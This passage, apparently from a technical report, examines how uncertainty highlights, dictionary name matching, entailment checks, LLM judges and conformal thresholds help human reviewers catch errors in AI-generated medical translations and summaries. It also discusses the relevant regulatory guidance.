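Interviews suggest that reviewers risk neglecting unmarked text. One U-Lens participant said there was "no way" they would end up verifying a sentence the system had not marked. Another admitted to reading unmarked text less carefully. Several programmers in the code study took the lack of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct.

The evidence from reviewers' behaviour is more mixed. The results for biomedical abstracts in the translation experiment show how much translators changed inside and outside the highlights. Each pair of columns compares translators who saw the highlights with those who edited the same text without them.

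| Language and highlights | Marked text, highlights visible | Same text, no highlights | Unmarked text, highlights visible | Same text, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, uncertainty | 18% | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| Italian, supervised | 18% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| Italian, human-made | 26% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 17% | 17% | 7% | 8% |
| Dutch, supervised | 20% | 21% | 6% | 9% |
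| Dutch, human-made | 21% | 20% | 5% | 8% |

Italian translators who saw highlights edited the unmarked text more than those who didn't, so highlights did not seem to make them neglect it. Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the unmarked text less and the marked text about the same amount, as we would expect if highlights drew attention away from the unmarked text. But not every edit corrects an error, and the translators who saw uncertainty highlights left the fewest major errors of the Dutch groups.

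The supervised highlights marked six of the planted errors in both languages and three in neither. Translators with these highlights edited 78% of the six marked errors, compared with 61% among those without highlights. For the three unmarked errors, the figures were 36% and 39%. A gain on marked errors with so little loss on unmarked ones would make highlights worthwhile, but the figures for unmarked errors rest on 18 chances to edit in each condition, too few to rule out a sizeable loss. Results also varied widely from error to error. All six translators without highlights edited a planted addition that the supervised highlights had failed to mark, but only three of the six with those highlights did.

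The edit model's highlights probably did not make programmers in the code study change less of the unmarked code. Programmers left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged when they had the highlights, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when they had none. The 79.3% figure includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked, and excluding them raises it to roughly 87%.

In a coding task to convert a number to base 7, the edit model highlighted a single character. Deleting it made the code pass the tests, but the code still failed in one untested case. Three of nine programmers with the edit model submitted this flawed solution, as did two of eleven without highlights. Those with the edit model did so about 40 seconds sooner. The numbers are too small to show over-reliance, but the example shows how a correct highlight can make an unfinished task look finished.

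Time pressure may explain part of the difference between the interviews and the editing logs. The professional translators had two weeks and had to edit every document in full. U-Lens users could check only five items, so they had to ignore most of the text. A clinician with three minutes to review a summary is closer to the U-Lens users' situation.

### Display choices

A highlighter can mark every token above an absolute threshold or a fixed share of each document, as the percentile shading in the GSK and Harvard system does. Suppose two narratives have 400 tokens each, with 4 tokens above 2 bits of entropy in the first and 60 in the second.

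| Rule | Marks in the first narrative | Marks in the second narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 bits | 4 | 60 |
| Top 10% of tokens | 40 | 40 |
| Above 2 bits, but at most 20 | 4 | 20 |

The absolute rule puts 36 fewer marks on the first narrative but highlights much of the second. A cap keeps the number of marks manageable but leaves 40 uncertain tokens in the second narrative unmarked, and a reviewer could easily conclude that those tokens had passed. The screen should therefore show how many marks the cap has removed, and a document far above the cap probably needs a full reading.

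No study has tested how many flags a page should have. Sarti and colleagues used only documents in which XCOMET-XXL had marked at most 30% of the words, so their results do not cover heavier marking. Even within that limit, editing time rose with the share of marked text. One programmer in the code study found marks every two or three lines so noisy that he ignored them all.

Using more than one shade can help reviewers decide where to start. Several programmers liked this because they could look at the most uncertain code first in a long file. Almost all of them rejected exact percentages, which were hard to interpret and took time to read. They also disliked a single score for the whole output because it did not help them locate the problem. The translation experiment used two levels, for minor and major errors, which are easier to learn than a continuous colour scale.

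Marked spans can be too long or too short to help reviewers. Half of the U-Lens participants said its smaller targets made the problem within a sentence clearer, and participants complained that the sentence labels often marked too many sentences. Longer spans also cover more correct text, which could slow reviewers down. Very short spans can be just as unhelpful if the reviewer cannot tell what is in doubt. In a safety report, marking "50 mg twice daily" may be better than marking only "50", because the reviewer can compare the whole instruction with the source.

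An explanation can make a highlight easier to act on. Programmers complained that they did not know whether to delete a highlighted token, change it or add something. Of the 18 U-Lens participants, 17 said the explanation cards helped them understand what was in question, but eight found the cards too long or repetitive. A language model writes these explanations without looking anything up, so a convincing one may be wrong.

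A link to the source lets the reviewer check the text directly. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart-failure patients that link important details to the original records. In a small pilot study, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. A display could attach a source link to each span it highlights as uncertain.

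For omissions, which highlights cannot show, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest notes in the margin.

Reviewers also need a way to turn highlights off. The translation software let users clear the marks from a passage, and U-Lens has an adjustable threshold. Hiding all the marks until the reviewer has read the document once might reduce neglect of unmarked text, because the first reading would cover everything equally. It would also take longer. The translation and code experiments showed highlights from the start, so a hospital cannot learn from them whether the extra reading would be worth the time.

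## Combining uncertainty scores with other checks

Uncertainty highlights miss confident errors and omitted words, so a drug-safety system also needs other kinds of checks. Hakim and colleagues start with an input-distance score, which can stop an unsuitable document before the model translates it, though it separated planted texts from genuine ones only moderately well. After translation, a program compares the drug and adverse-event names in the source with those in the output. A second uncertainty score, token entropy, then determines which words to shade for the reviewer.

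The researchers argue for removing some errors before anyone reads the text, because a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember the name as part of the case.

### Comparing names in the source and the translation

The name comparison, MISMATCH, uses two dictionaries. One is GSK's own list of drugs. The other is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, whose 28,000 preferred terms give drug-safety staff a standard name for each adverse event. The comparison has four steps:

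1. The program searches the Japanese report and the English translation for terms in the two dictionaries.
2. It links brand names to generic names, so that both count as the same drug.
3. It sets aside every term that appears in both texts.
4. If any term is left over, the case leaves normal processing for automatic correction or a human check.

Suppose a report mentions three drugs and the translation also mentions three.

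| Drug in the Japanese report | Drug in the translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentin | amoxicillin and clavulanic acid | Match, through the brand-to-generic link |
| paracetamol | paracetamol | Match |
| prednisolone | – | Flag: only in the source |
| – | warfarin | Flag: only in the translation |

The reviewer's screen shows unmatched drugs in red and unmatched adverse events in yellow. The comparison works in both directions, so it catches the missing prednisolone as well as the invented warfarin.

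In the random sample of 20 reviewed translations, MISMATCH flagged every drug name that the model had invented, but it missed some misspellings because the translation also spelled the drug correctly elsewhere. The correct spelling matches the name in the source, and the program does not recognise the misspelled version as a drug. It flags a misspelled drug only when the translation misspells it every time, which leaves the name in the source without a match.

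The method misses other kinds of errors too. If the model added a nonexistent drug to an otherwise complete translation, the program would miss it because the drug is in no dictionary. The program would also pass a translation that named the right two drugs but swapped their doses, or one that presented a medicine the patient was also taking as the suspected cause. Reviewers listed mistakes about such accompanying medicines among the most frequent "other errors".

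Adverse events were much harder to match. For each text, the researchers calculated a miss rate, the share of its terms with no match in the other text. They expected a rate of zero for the contractor's human translations, but many had high miss rates for adverse events. Part of the reason may be that reporters use ordinary wording, such as "felt sick" where the dictionary has "nausea". Hakim and colleagues attribute every miss rate above zero to gaps in the dictionaries or to misspellings, but their own experts found added or missing information in most of the contractor's translations, so some of the unmatched terms probably reflected real translation errors.

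### What 20 cases can establish

Hakim and colleagues want to be able to state in advance that certain errors cannot occur. Twenty cases cannot support such a statement. What matters statistically is the number of invented names that the check faced, since a case without one doesn't test it. If a check catches all n of the errors it faces, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

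highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Invented names, all caught | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, the check could still be missing one in seven invented names. GSK's database has grown by roughly 200,000 cases a year. If 1% of 200,000 translations contained an invented name and the check missed 1% of those, 20 would get through each year.

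The rule's logic is a stronger reason to trust the check than the sample is. Unless the software has a fault, the program will flag any drug name that is in the dictionary, spelled correctly and found only in the translation. It is uncertain how often names meet these conditions, so a company could learn more by testing hundreds of misspelled, newly launched and nonexistent drug names than by drawing another 20 random cases.

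The test also covered only one kind of never event. Hakim and colleagues name another: errors about dechallenge and rechallenge, which are what happened when the patient stopped the drug and when they took it again. This is important evidence about whether the drug caused the harm. The reviewers found such errors in 13 of the 210 translations, and comparing names can't detect them.

### Checking each statement against the source

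An entailment check against the source does not depend on the writing model's probabilities, so it can catch an invented symptom even if the model gave it a probability of 0.99.

*uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses entailment to correct clinical summaries. For each sentence of a draft, a natural language inference model estimates the probability that the source entails it, contradicts it or does neither. The program keeps the sentence if the probability of entailment is above a threshold, and removes it if the other two probabilities together exceed a second threshold. It splits any sentence that meets neither condition into single facts and scores each one again.

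Suppose the draft reads "The aortic root is mildly dilated and the patient reported no symptoms", and the sentence gets an entailment probability of 0.55. When the program splits the sentence into two facts, the first might score 0.95 and the second 0.10, so it keeps the first and deletes the second. Splitting avoids a problem in the radiology study, where deleting whole uncertain sentences also removed correct findings.

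The system scored an average of 11.8% higher on measures of faithfulness than earlier methods based on GPT-4. One of these measures was an entailment score, which the system was almost certain to improve because it deletes statements with low entailment. Doctors' preferences are better evidence. In difficult cases, where a summary had invented or missing information, they preferred the new system's version six times as often as the earlier method's. In straightforward cases, they liked both equally.

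A drug-safety translation would be harder for the inference model, which would have to compare Japanese with English. The model can also be wrong with high confidence, for example about a negation or an abbreviation.

### Finding what is missing

A program can look for omissions by reversing the entailment test and checking whether each fact in the source follows from the output. This suits translation, where the output should include everything in the source.

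For summaries, Nagar and colleagues select key sentences from the source and key phrases from the summary, then compare their embeddings. A source sentence's coverage is its similarity to the closest phrase:

coverage(i) = max over j of similarity(source sentence i, summary phrase j)

The similarities in this example are made up.

| Source sentence | "chest pain" | "aspirin 75 mg" | "discharged home" | Coverage |
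|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted with chest pain | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Started on aspirin 75 mg daily | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Severe allergy to penicillin | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program would report the allergy as missing. It would then copy the sentence word for word from the source, to avoid inventing anything new, and insert it where the resulting text has the lowest perplexity.

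Embedding similarity is a rough substitute for meaning. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" have similar embeddings, so a summary that reversed the finding could count as covering it. A long source sentence can also count as covered when the summary mentions only one of its five facts. If the program doesn't select the sentence about an allergy as a key sentence, it won't flag a summary that omits the allergy.

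### Looking facts up

A retrieval-based fact check searches a trusted collection, such as drug labels, for passages about a claim, then uses a model to classify whether they support it. Unlike an entailment check against the source, this can catch errors in the source itself.

In drug safety, when a fact check flags a translation, somebody should compare it with the source before changing it. Suppose a translation states that a patient took 50 mg of amlodipine a day, but the drug label gives a usual maximum of 10 mg. If the original Japanese report gives 5 mg, the model has made a tenfold error. If the report gives 50 mg, the translation is right and the patient may have had an overdose, which the safety team needs to know about. A program that automatically "corrected" the dose would destroy evidence of a possible overdose.

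A simpler check uses quotations. *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024), the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) guide for regulators' own staff, recommends having a model quote exact sentences from the documents it summarises. A program can then search the documents to confirm that each quotation appears in them, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

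### A second model as judge

A large language model can also check the whole output against the source, list the errors and rate how serious they are. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained models to do this using a method called MedVAL. The models give each output a risk level from 1 to 4. Expert review is unnecessary at level 1, optional at level 2 and required at level 3. At level 4, an expert has to rewrite the text.

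The training needs no labels from doctors. GPT-4o writes one clean output and one with deliberate errors of severity δ, which is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. It then acts as a judge and grades both. The researchers measure how well the grades agree with the intended severity:

M = 1 − [c² + (p − δ)² + (p − c − δ)²] / 6

Here c is the grade for the clean output and p is the grade for the altered one. The filter keeps examples with an M of at least 0.9, which are then used to train other models. If δ is 0.67, c is 0 and p is 0.33, M is 0.96 and the filter keeps the example. If p is 0 instead, M falls to 0.85 and the filter drops it. The filter therefore allows a disagreement of one risk level but not two.

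Twelve physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, and the researchers tested the judges against these grades. In the table, levels 1 and 2 count as safe, and levels 3 and 4 count as unsafe.

| Judge | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 9% | 96% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 92% | 56% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 86% | 64% | 0.80 |
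| Qwen3-4B, trained | 84% | 75% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 84% | 86% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, trained | 79% | 91% | 0.85 |

Across five models, training raised the average F1 from 0.66 to 0.83. Most of that gain came from Llama-3.2-3B, which had been almost useless as a judge. Without it, the average rose only from 0.79 to 0.83. Training made GPT-4o slightly worse at this task, because it began to miss more unsafe outputs. Its 8% improvement, which the paper's abstract highlights, was on the finer task of assigning all four levels.

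The test outputs were also unusually bad. The researchers had asked for errors in about three-quarters of them, and the published figures imply that about 56% were unsafe. If a hospital used the untrained GPT-4o judge on 1,000 drafts, 50 of them unsafe, the judge would catch 42 of the unsafe drafts and raise 132 false alarms, so about one flag in four would be correct. Deliberate errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, although judges newer than GPT-4o are probably better at recognising both.

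The task closest to drug-safety translation was translating hospital notes into Spanish. On this task, GPT-4o's F1 for the four risk levels rose from 0.44 before training to 0.48 after, compared with a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 on questions about medicines. The bilingual physicians agreed with each other more closely on the translations than physicians did on any other task, so ambiguous cases don't explain the weak result.

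### How much two checks catch together

Using two checks together can catch far more errors than using either alone, or no more than the better one catches, depending on how much the errors they catch overlap. If a batch of documents contains 100 errors, and one check catches 60 of them and another catches 50, the two together catch between 60 and 100.

| How the catches overlap | Errors both catch | Errors at least one catches |
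|---|---|---|
| Everything the second catches, the first does too | 50 | 60 |
| The misses are independent | 30 | 80 |
| The overlap is as small as possible | 10 | 100 |

The middle figure comes from multiplying the two miss rates (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so 20 errors get past both checks. This calculation is valid only if the misses are independent, which vendors and safety teams may be tempted to assume without testing.

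Token entropy and agreement among samples both depend on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, so both tend to miss its confident errors. In the ReXTrust study of radiology reports, adding a sampling method to a trained detector barely helped. A drug dictionary can add more to an entropy score than agreement among samples can, because it contains information that did not come from the model.

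Errors that both checks miss are hard to count because someone has to read whole documents to find them. A common shortcut is to estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the numbers that each check catches and dividing by the number that both catch. If there are 100 errors and the checks catch 60 and 50 of them, independent misses would leave about 30 caught by both, and 60 × 50 / 30 gives the correct total of 100. But if both checks catch the same 45 errors, the estimate falls to 67. The checks have found 65 different errors between them, so the team would believe that only two remained when there were 35.

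Combining checks also changes the number of false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, each check wrongly flags 5% of the supported sentences, and the checks' mistakes are independent.

| When the system raises a flag | Unsupported sentences caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 30 | 48 | 39% |
| Either check | 40 | 93 | 30% |
| Both checks | 15 | 2 | 86% |

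Flagging text when either check finds a problem suits errors that could hurt someone, such as a wrong drug name. Requiring both checks to find a problem would make sense where the system acts automatically, for example by deleting a sentence, and a person reads the rest anyway.

### Running checks in sequence

The GSK and Harvard system runs its safeguards in sequence, so each can catch problems the previous one missed. But Hakim and colleagues tested them one at a time, so nobody knows what share of errors the whole pipeline would catch.

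Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, did test a full sequence of checks, but the checks were rules, not uncertainty scores. Their system applies five checks to a model's clinical advice, covering format, completeness, use of software tools, the limits of what the model may decide, and consistency when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If an output fails, the system prompts the model to repair it. If the repair fails, the system withholds the output and refers the case to a clinician.

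With that referral in place, no more than 6% of the outputs that reached users broke a rule for each of the five models. But the models left very different amounts of work to clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 delivered more than 99% of its outputs, while the small Qwen 2.5 model delivered fewer than half and referred the rest. Much of the safety came from referring outputs to a person. When the researchers switched off the referral, Qwen's violation rate rose to between 44% and 50%.

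An output can also pass all five checks and still be unsafe. On 2,935 scenarios based on patients at three hospital sites, none of the Llama 3.1 70B outputs that the system delivered violated a rule. An emergency physician then reviewed 30 delivered outputs and rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. All five contained errors of clinical reasoning that none of the rules covered, such as misreading a laboratory result. With one physician and 30 outputs, the rate of harmful outputs is only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 7% to 34%.

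The team also tried adding a critic model to predict which outputs needed attention. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the target of 0.70, and adding it did not improve on the rules with repair. An extra check can fail to help even if it examines the text in a new way.

### Trained ensembles

A program can feed the scores from all the checks into a small classifier that learns how much weight to give each, rather than flagging text on each check separately. For example, a logistic regression might take a sentence's token entropy, its entailment probability and the result of the dictionary comparison, and return a single probability of error. Training can also reverse a misleading score, such as average entropy in the GSK and Harvard test.

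Ensembles have mostly produced modest measured gains, including the one that combined token distances with claim-conditioned probability. Aali and colleagues combined the verdicts of three trained open models and got an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the best single model. Together, the three models caught 90% of unsafe outputs but passed only 69% of safe ones. Combining two OpenAI models gave an F1 of 0.864, compared with 0.858 for untrained GPT-4o. All these judges were trained on examples that GPT-4o created and filtered, so they probably shared some of its blind spots.

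Larger gains are possible when the new information comes from the source, as in Reverse Probing, although its training on expert labels explains part of its lead. A program can also use the source to decide how much a model's own uncertainty should count. If S is the probability that the source supports a claim, then

P(true) = S × P(true if supported) + (1 − S) × P(true if unsupported)

For a supported claim, the main risk is that the source is wrong. An unsupported claim rests on the model's memory, so the model's confidence matters more. Suppose supported claims are true 97% of the time, and S is the probability that a claim is supported. If a claim has S = 0.9 and a 30% chance of being true without support, its overall probability of being true is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.90. With S = 0.1 and a 60% chance without support, the same calculation gives 0.64.

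This is sensible for answering medical questions, but a translation check should use S alone. If the Japanese report never mentions recovery, a confident guess that the patient recovered should not score better for probably being true.

### Letting a cheap score choose what to check

Some checks are too slow or expensive to run on everything, particularly if a person does the checking. A system can use a quick score to choose which claims get those checks. The entailment system by Nagar and colleagues does this by splitting only the sentences whose first score was unclear.

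This saving means missing some errors, because the more intensive check is not run on claims that the uncertainty score passes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the uncertainty score ranks the claims as well as the score in the selective-review example ranked discharge summaries. If the more intensive check catches 90% of the unsupported claims it examines, the results are as follows.

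| Claims sent to the expensive check | Unsupported claims among them | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 34 |
| 200 | 57 | 51 |
| 500 | 86 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 |

Sending only a fifth of the claims to the second check cuts the cost by 80% but lets 49 errors through instead of 10. These will include most of the model's confident errors, which are the main reason for having a second kind of check. A team can reduce the damage by sending certain claims, such as every drug name and dose, whatever their uncertainty. It should also send a random sample of the low-scoring claims, because otherwise it will never learn what the uncertainty score misses.

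### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a soft check's threshold so that the long-run rate of a particular mistake stays below a chosen limit. They apply to almost any score because their guarantee depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a team wants to miss at most 10% of unsupported statements. It collects n unsupported statements, computes their uncertainty scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. With α as the permitted miss rate, the threshold is the score in position

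k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 99 unsupported statements, k is 10, so the team flags anything that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of them. If the next unsupported statement is of the same kind as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are ranked by score. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which happens 10% of the time.

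The method needs a lot of labelling when errors are rare. For a miss rate of 1%, it needs at least 99 unsupported statements. With fewer, k rounds down to zero and the method can meet its guarantee only by flagging everything. If 5% of statements are unsupported, experts must read about 2,000 to find 99.

Conformal calibration can guarantee a score's miss rate, but it doesn't limit false alarms or make the score any better at finding errors. If the score is unrelated to errors, the method still achieves a 10% miss rate, but only by flagging about 90% of all statements.

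The limit is also an average, so with 99 examples the true miss rate for a particular threshold could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%, depending on which examples the team happened to collect. The overall miss rate can also be low when the check misses many errors of one type. If nine in ten errors are wrong dates and the rest are wrong drug names, a check that misses 5% of the wrong dates and 55% of the wrong drug names still has an overall miss rate of 10%. A team can set a separate threshold for drug names, but it needs enough labelled drug-name errors to do so.

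Above all, future documents have to resemble the labelled ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new examples should not change their joint probability. Statements from one document tend to resemble each other, so 99 errors from three bad translations are weaker evidence than 99 errors from 99 translations.

Changing the model breaks the assumption. Suppose the scores of unsupported statements follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about 0.72 then misses 10% of these statements. If the company installs a more confident model and the mean falls to 1, the same threshold misses 39%. The new model may make fewer errors overall, but the guaranteed 10% miss rate no longer holds for the errors it makes.

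A new type of document can cause the same harm. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of problems in drug manufacturing. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Problems there weren't described with the words it relied on, such as "sterile", so it rated them all medium or low, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, and the team saw the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

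A team should recalibrate after changing the model, the prompt or the kind of document. It can watch for gradual changes by comparing new scores with those of the calibration set, and an input-distance score may help identify new kinds of documents. Neither check shows whether the miss rate has changed, so people also have to read a random sample that includes unflagged text.

### What medicines regulators ask for

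The most specific European text on confidence thresholds, *Annex 22*, is still a draft and covers AI in drug manufacturing, not drug safety. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectors, drew it up and published it jointly with the European Commission. Under the draft, companies would log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable and set a threshold so that a model answers only when suitable. For very low scores, they would consider having the model return "undecided". They would also have to evaluate whether a model needs retesting after any change and regularly monitor whether its inputs had drifted.

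The draft treats human review as part of the system to be tested. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and consistency. The standard for the model must also be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well its staff do the job. Few of the hospital and drug-safety studies provide this baseline.

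The draft excludes large language models from its scope and states that companies should not use them in critical manufacturing applications. That may change, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA was reassessing the exclusion and had arranged a workshop on it for the end of June 2026. According to EMA (2026), the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. The text was still a draft in early November 2026.

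For drug safety, the main finished guidance is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report written by regulators, companies and academics brought together by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). It is not law. Its central advice is to match human oversight to the risk, and to use a risk assessment to justify any major process that runs without a person involved. A company might start by having people check a large share of outputs, then reduce that share as evidence of good performance accumulates. After changing the system, it should focus checks on whatever the change affects.

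CIOMS lists confidence scores as a possible safeguard but doesn't set a numerical threshold. It also describes a system that sends cases it has difficulty processing to a specialist, which is what an uncertainty threshold is usually for. It cites the GSK and Harvard system as an example of guardrails against invented content, but Vijay Kara and Andrew Bate of GSK helped write both publications, so the citation isn't an independent endorsement.

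According to the CIOMS report, people miss rare errors more often than common ones, so a better model can make its remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch. To counter complacency, the report suggests exercises in which trainers plant false outputs for staff to find. A company could also use these exercises to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss.

Under EMA's 2024 principles, which are also final, regulators' staff should review all output from language models and look harder when the stakes are higher. The principles don't mention confidence thresholds. In January 2026, EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration jointly published principles for good AI practice in drug development. EMA also plans to write more detailed advice on AI in pharmacovigilance with its drug-safety committee, as a set of questions and answers. When EMA described this plan at a February 2026 meeting,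 companies asked for clear rules on acceptable uses of generative AI. The regulators replied that they had no position yet, and that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context.
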